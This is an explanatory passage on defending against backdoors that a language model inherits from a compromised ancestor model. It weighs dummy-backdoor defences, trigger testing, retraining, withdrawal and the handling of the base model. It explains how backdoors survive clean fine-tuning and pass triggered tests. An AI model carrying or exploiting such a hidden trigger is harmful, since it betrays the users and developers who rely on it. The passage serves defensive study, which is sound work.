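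A company could plant a harmless backdoor in a suspect model and then remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's as well. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues propose a related defence. They found that when they added known backdoors to a compromised model, its internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors moved closer together. Further training to restore normal answers could then affect both. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also aims to remove unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms they share with a planted one.

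### What to do about a compromised ancestor

A developer who learns that an ancestor is compromised can test its descendants, retrain them or withdraw them.

If the trigger is known, the first step is to test the models with it. Testing would spare the company in the example from withdrawing 140 listed models that no longer respond to the trigger. But if a model behaves normally in 300 triggered tests, the backdoor could still work about 1% of the time. It might also require the trigger to be in a certain position or the model to have a certain system prompt, so the tests should cover the conditions in which people use the model. If the trigger is unknown, normal behavior in tests is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

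Further training on clean data is the easiest form of retraining, but it may leave the backdoor in place. Boisvert and colleagues trained compromised agents on a clean version of the data used to poison them, and the backdoors survived. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors, although a more specialised method has improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. If the trigger is known, the developer can train the model to ignore it, then check that variants of it have also stopped working.

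A safer option is to start again from an unrelated base and repeat the fine-tuning. This is often affordable, because fine-tuning usually costs far less than making the base. If the backdoor came from a teacher or a dataset rather than the old base, the developer also has to replace the poisoned data. The new base might have a backdoor of its own, but it wouldn't be the one that attackers already know how to use.

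Withdrawing a model is the only certain way to stop the backdoor from working in the developer's own product. If the company withdrew all 280 listed models, it would remove 140 carriers and lose 140 models in which the backdoor no longer worked. The 60 carriers missing from its records would stay in use. The company would also need to check that the replacements don't descend from the same ancestor.

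Deleting a compromised base model doesn't affect the copies and descendants that other people have already downloaded, and it makes it harder for those people to test whether their models descend from the base model or to search the base model for the trigger. The publisher could stop offering the model to the public but keep a copy for investigators. Announcing the trigger would let owners test their models, but it would also let anyone exploit the backdoor in models whose owners don't know where those models came from.
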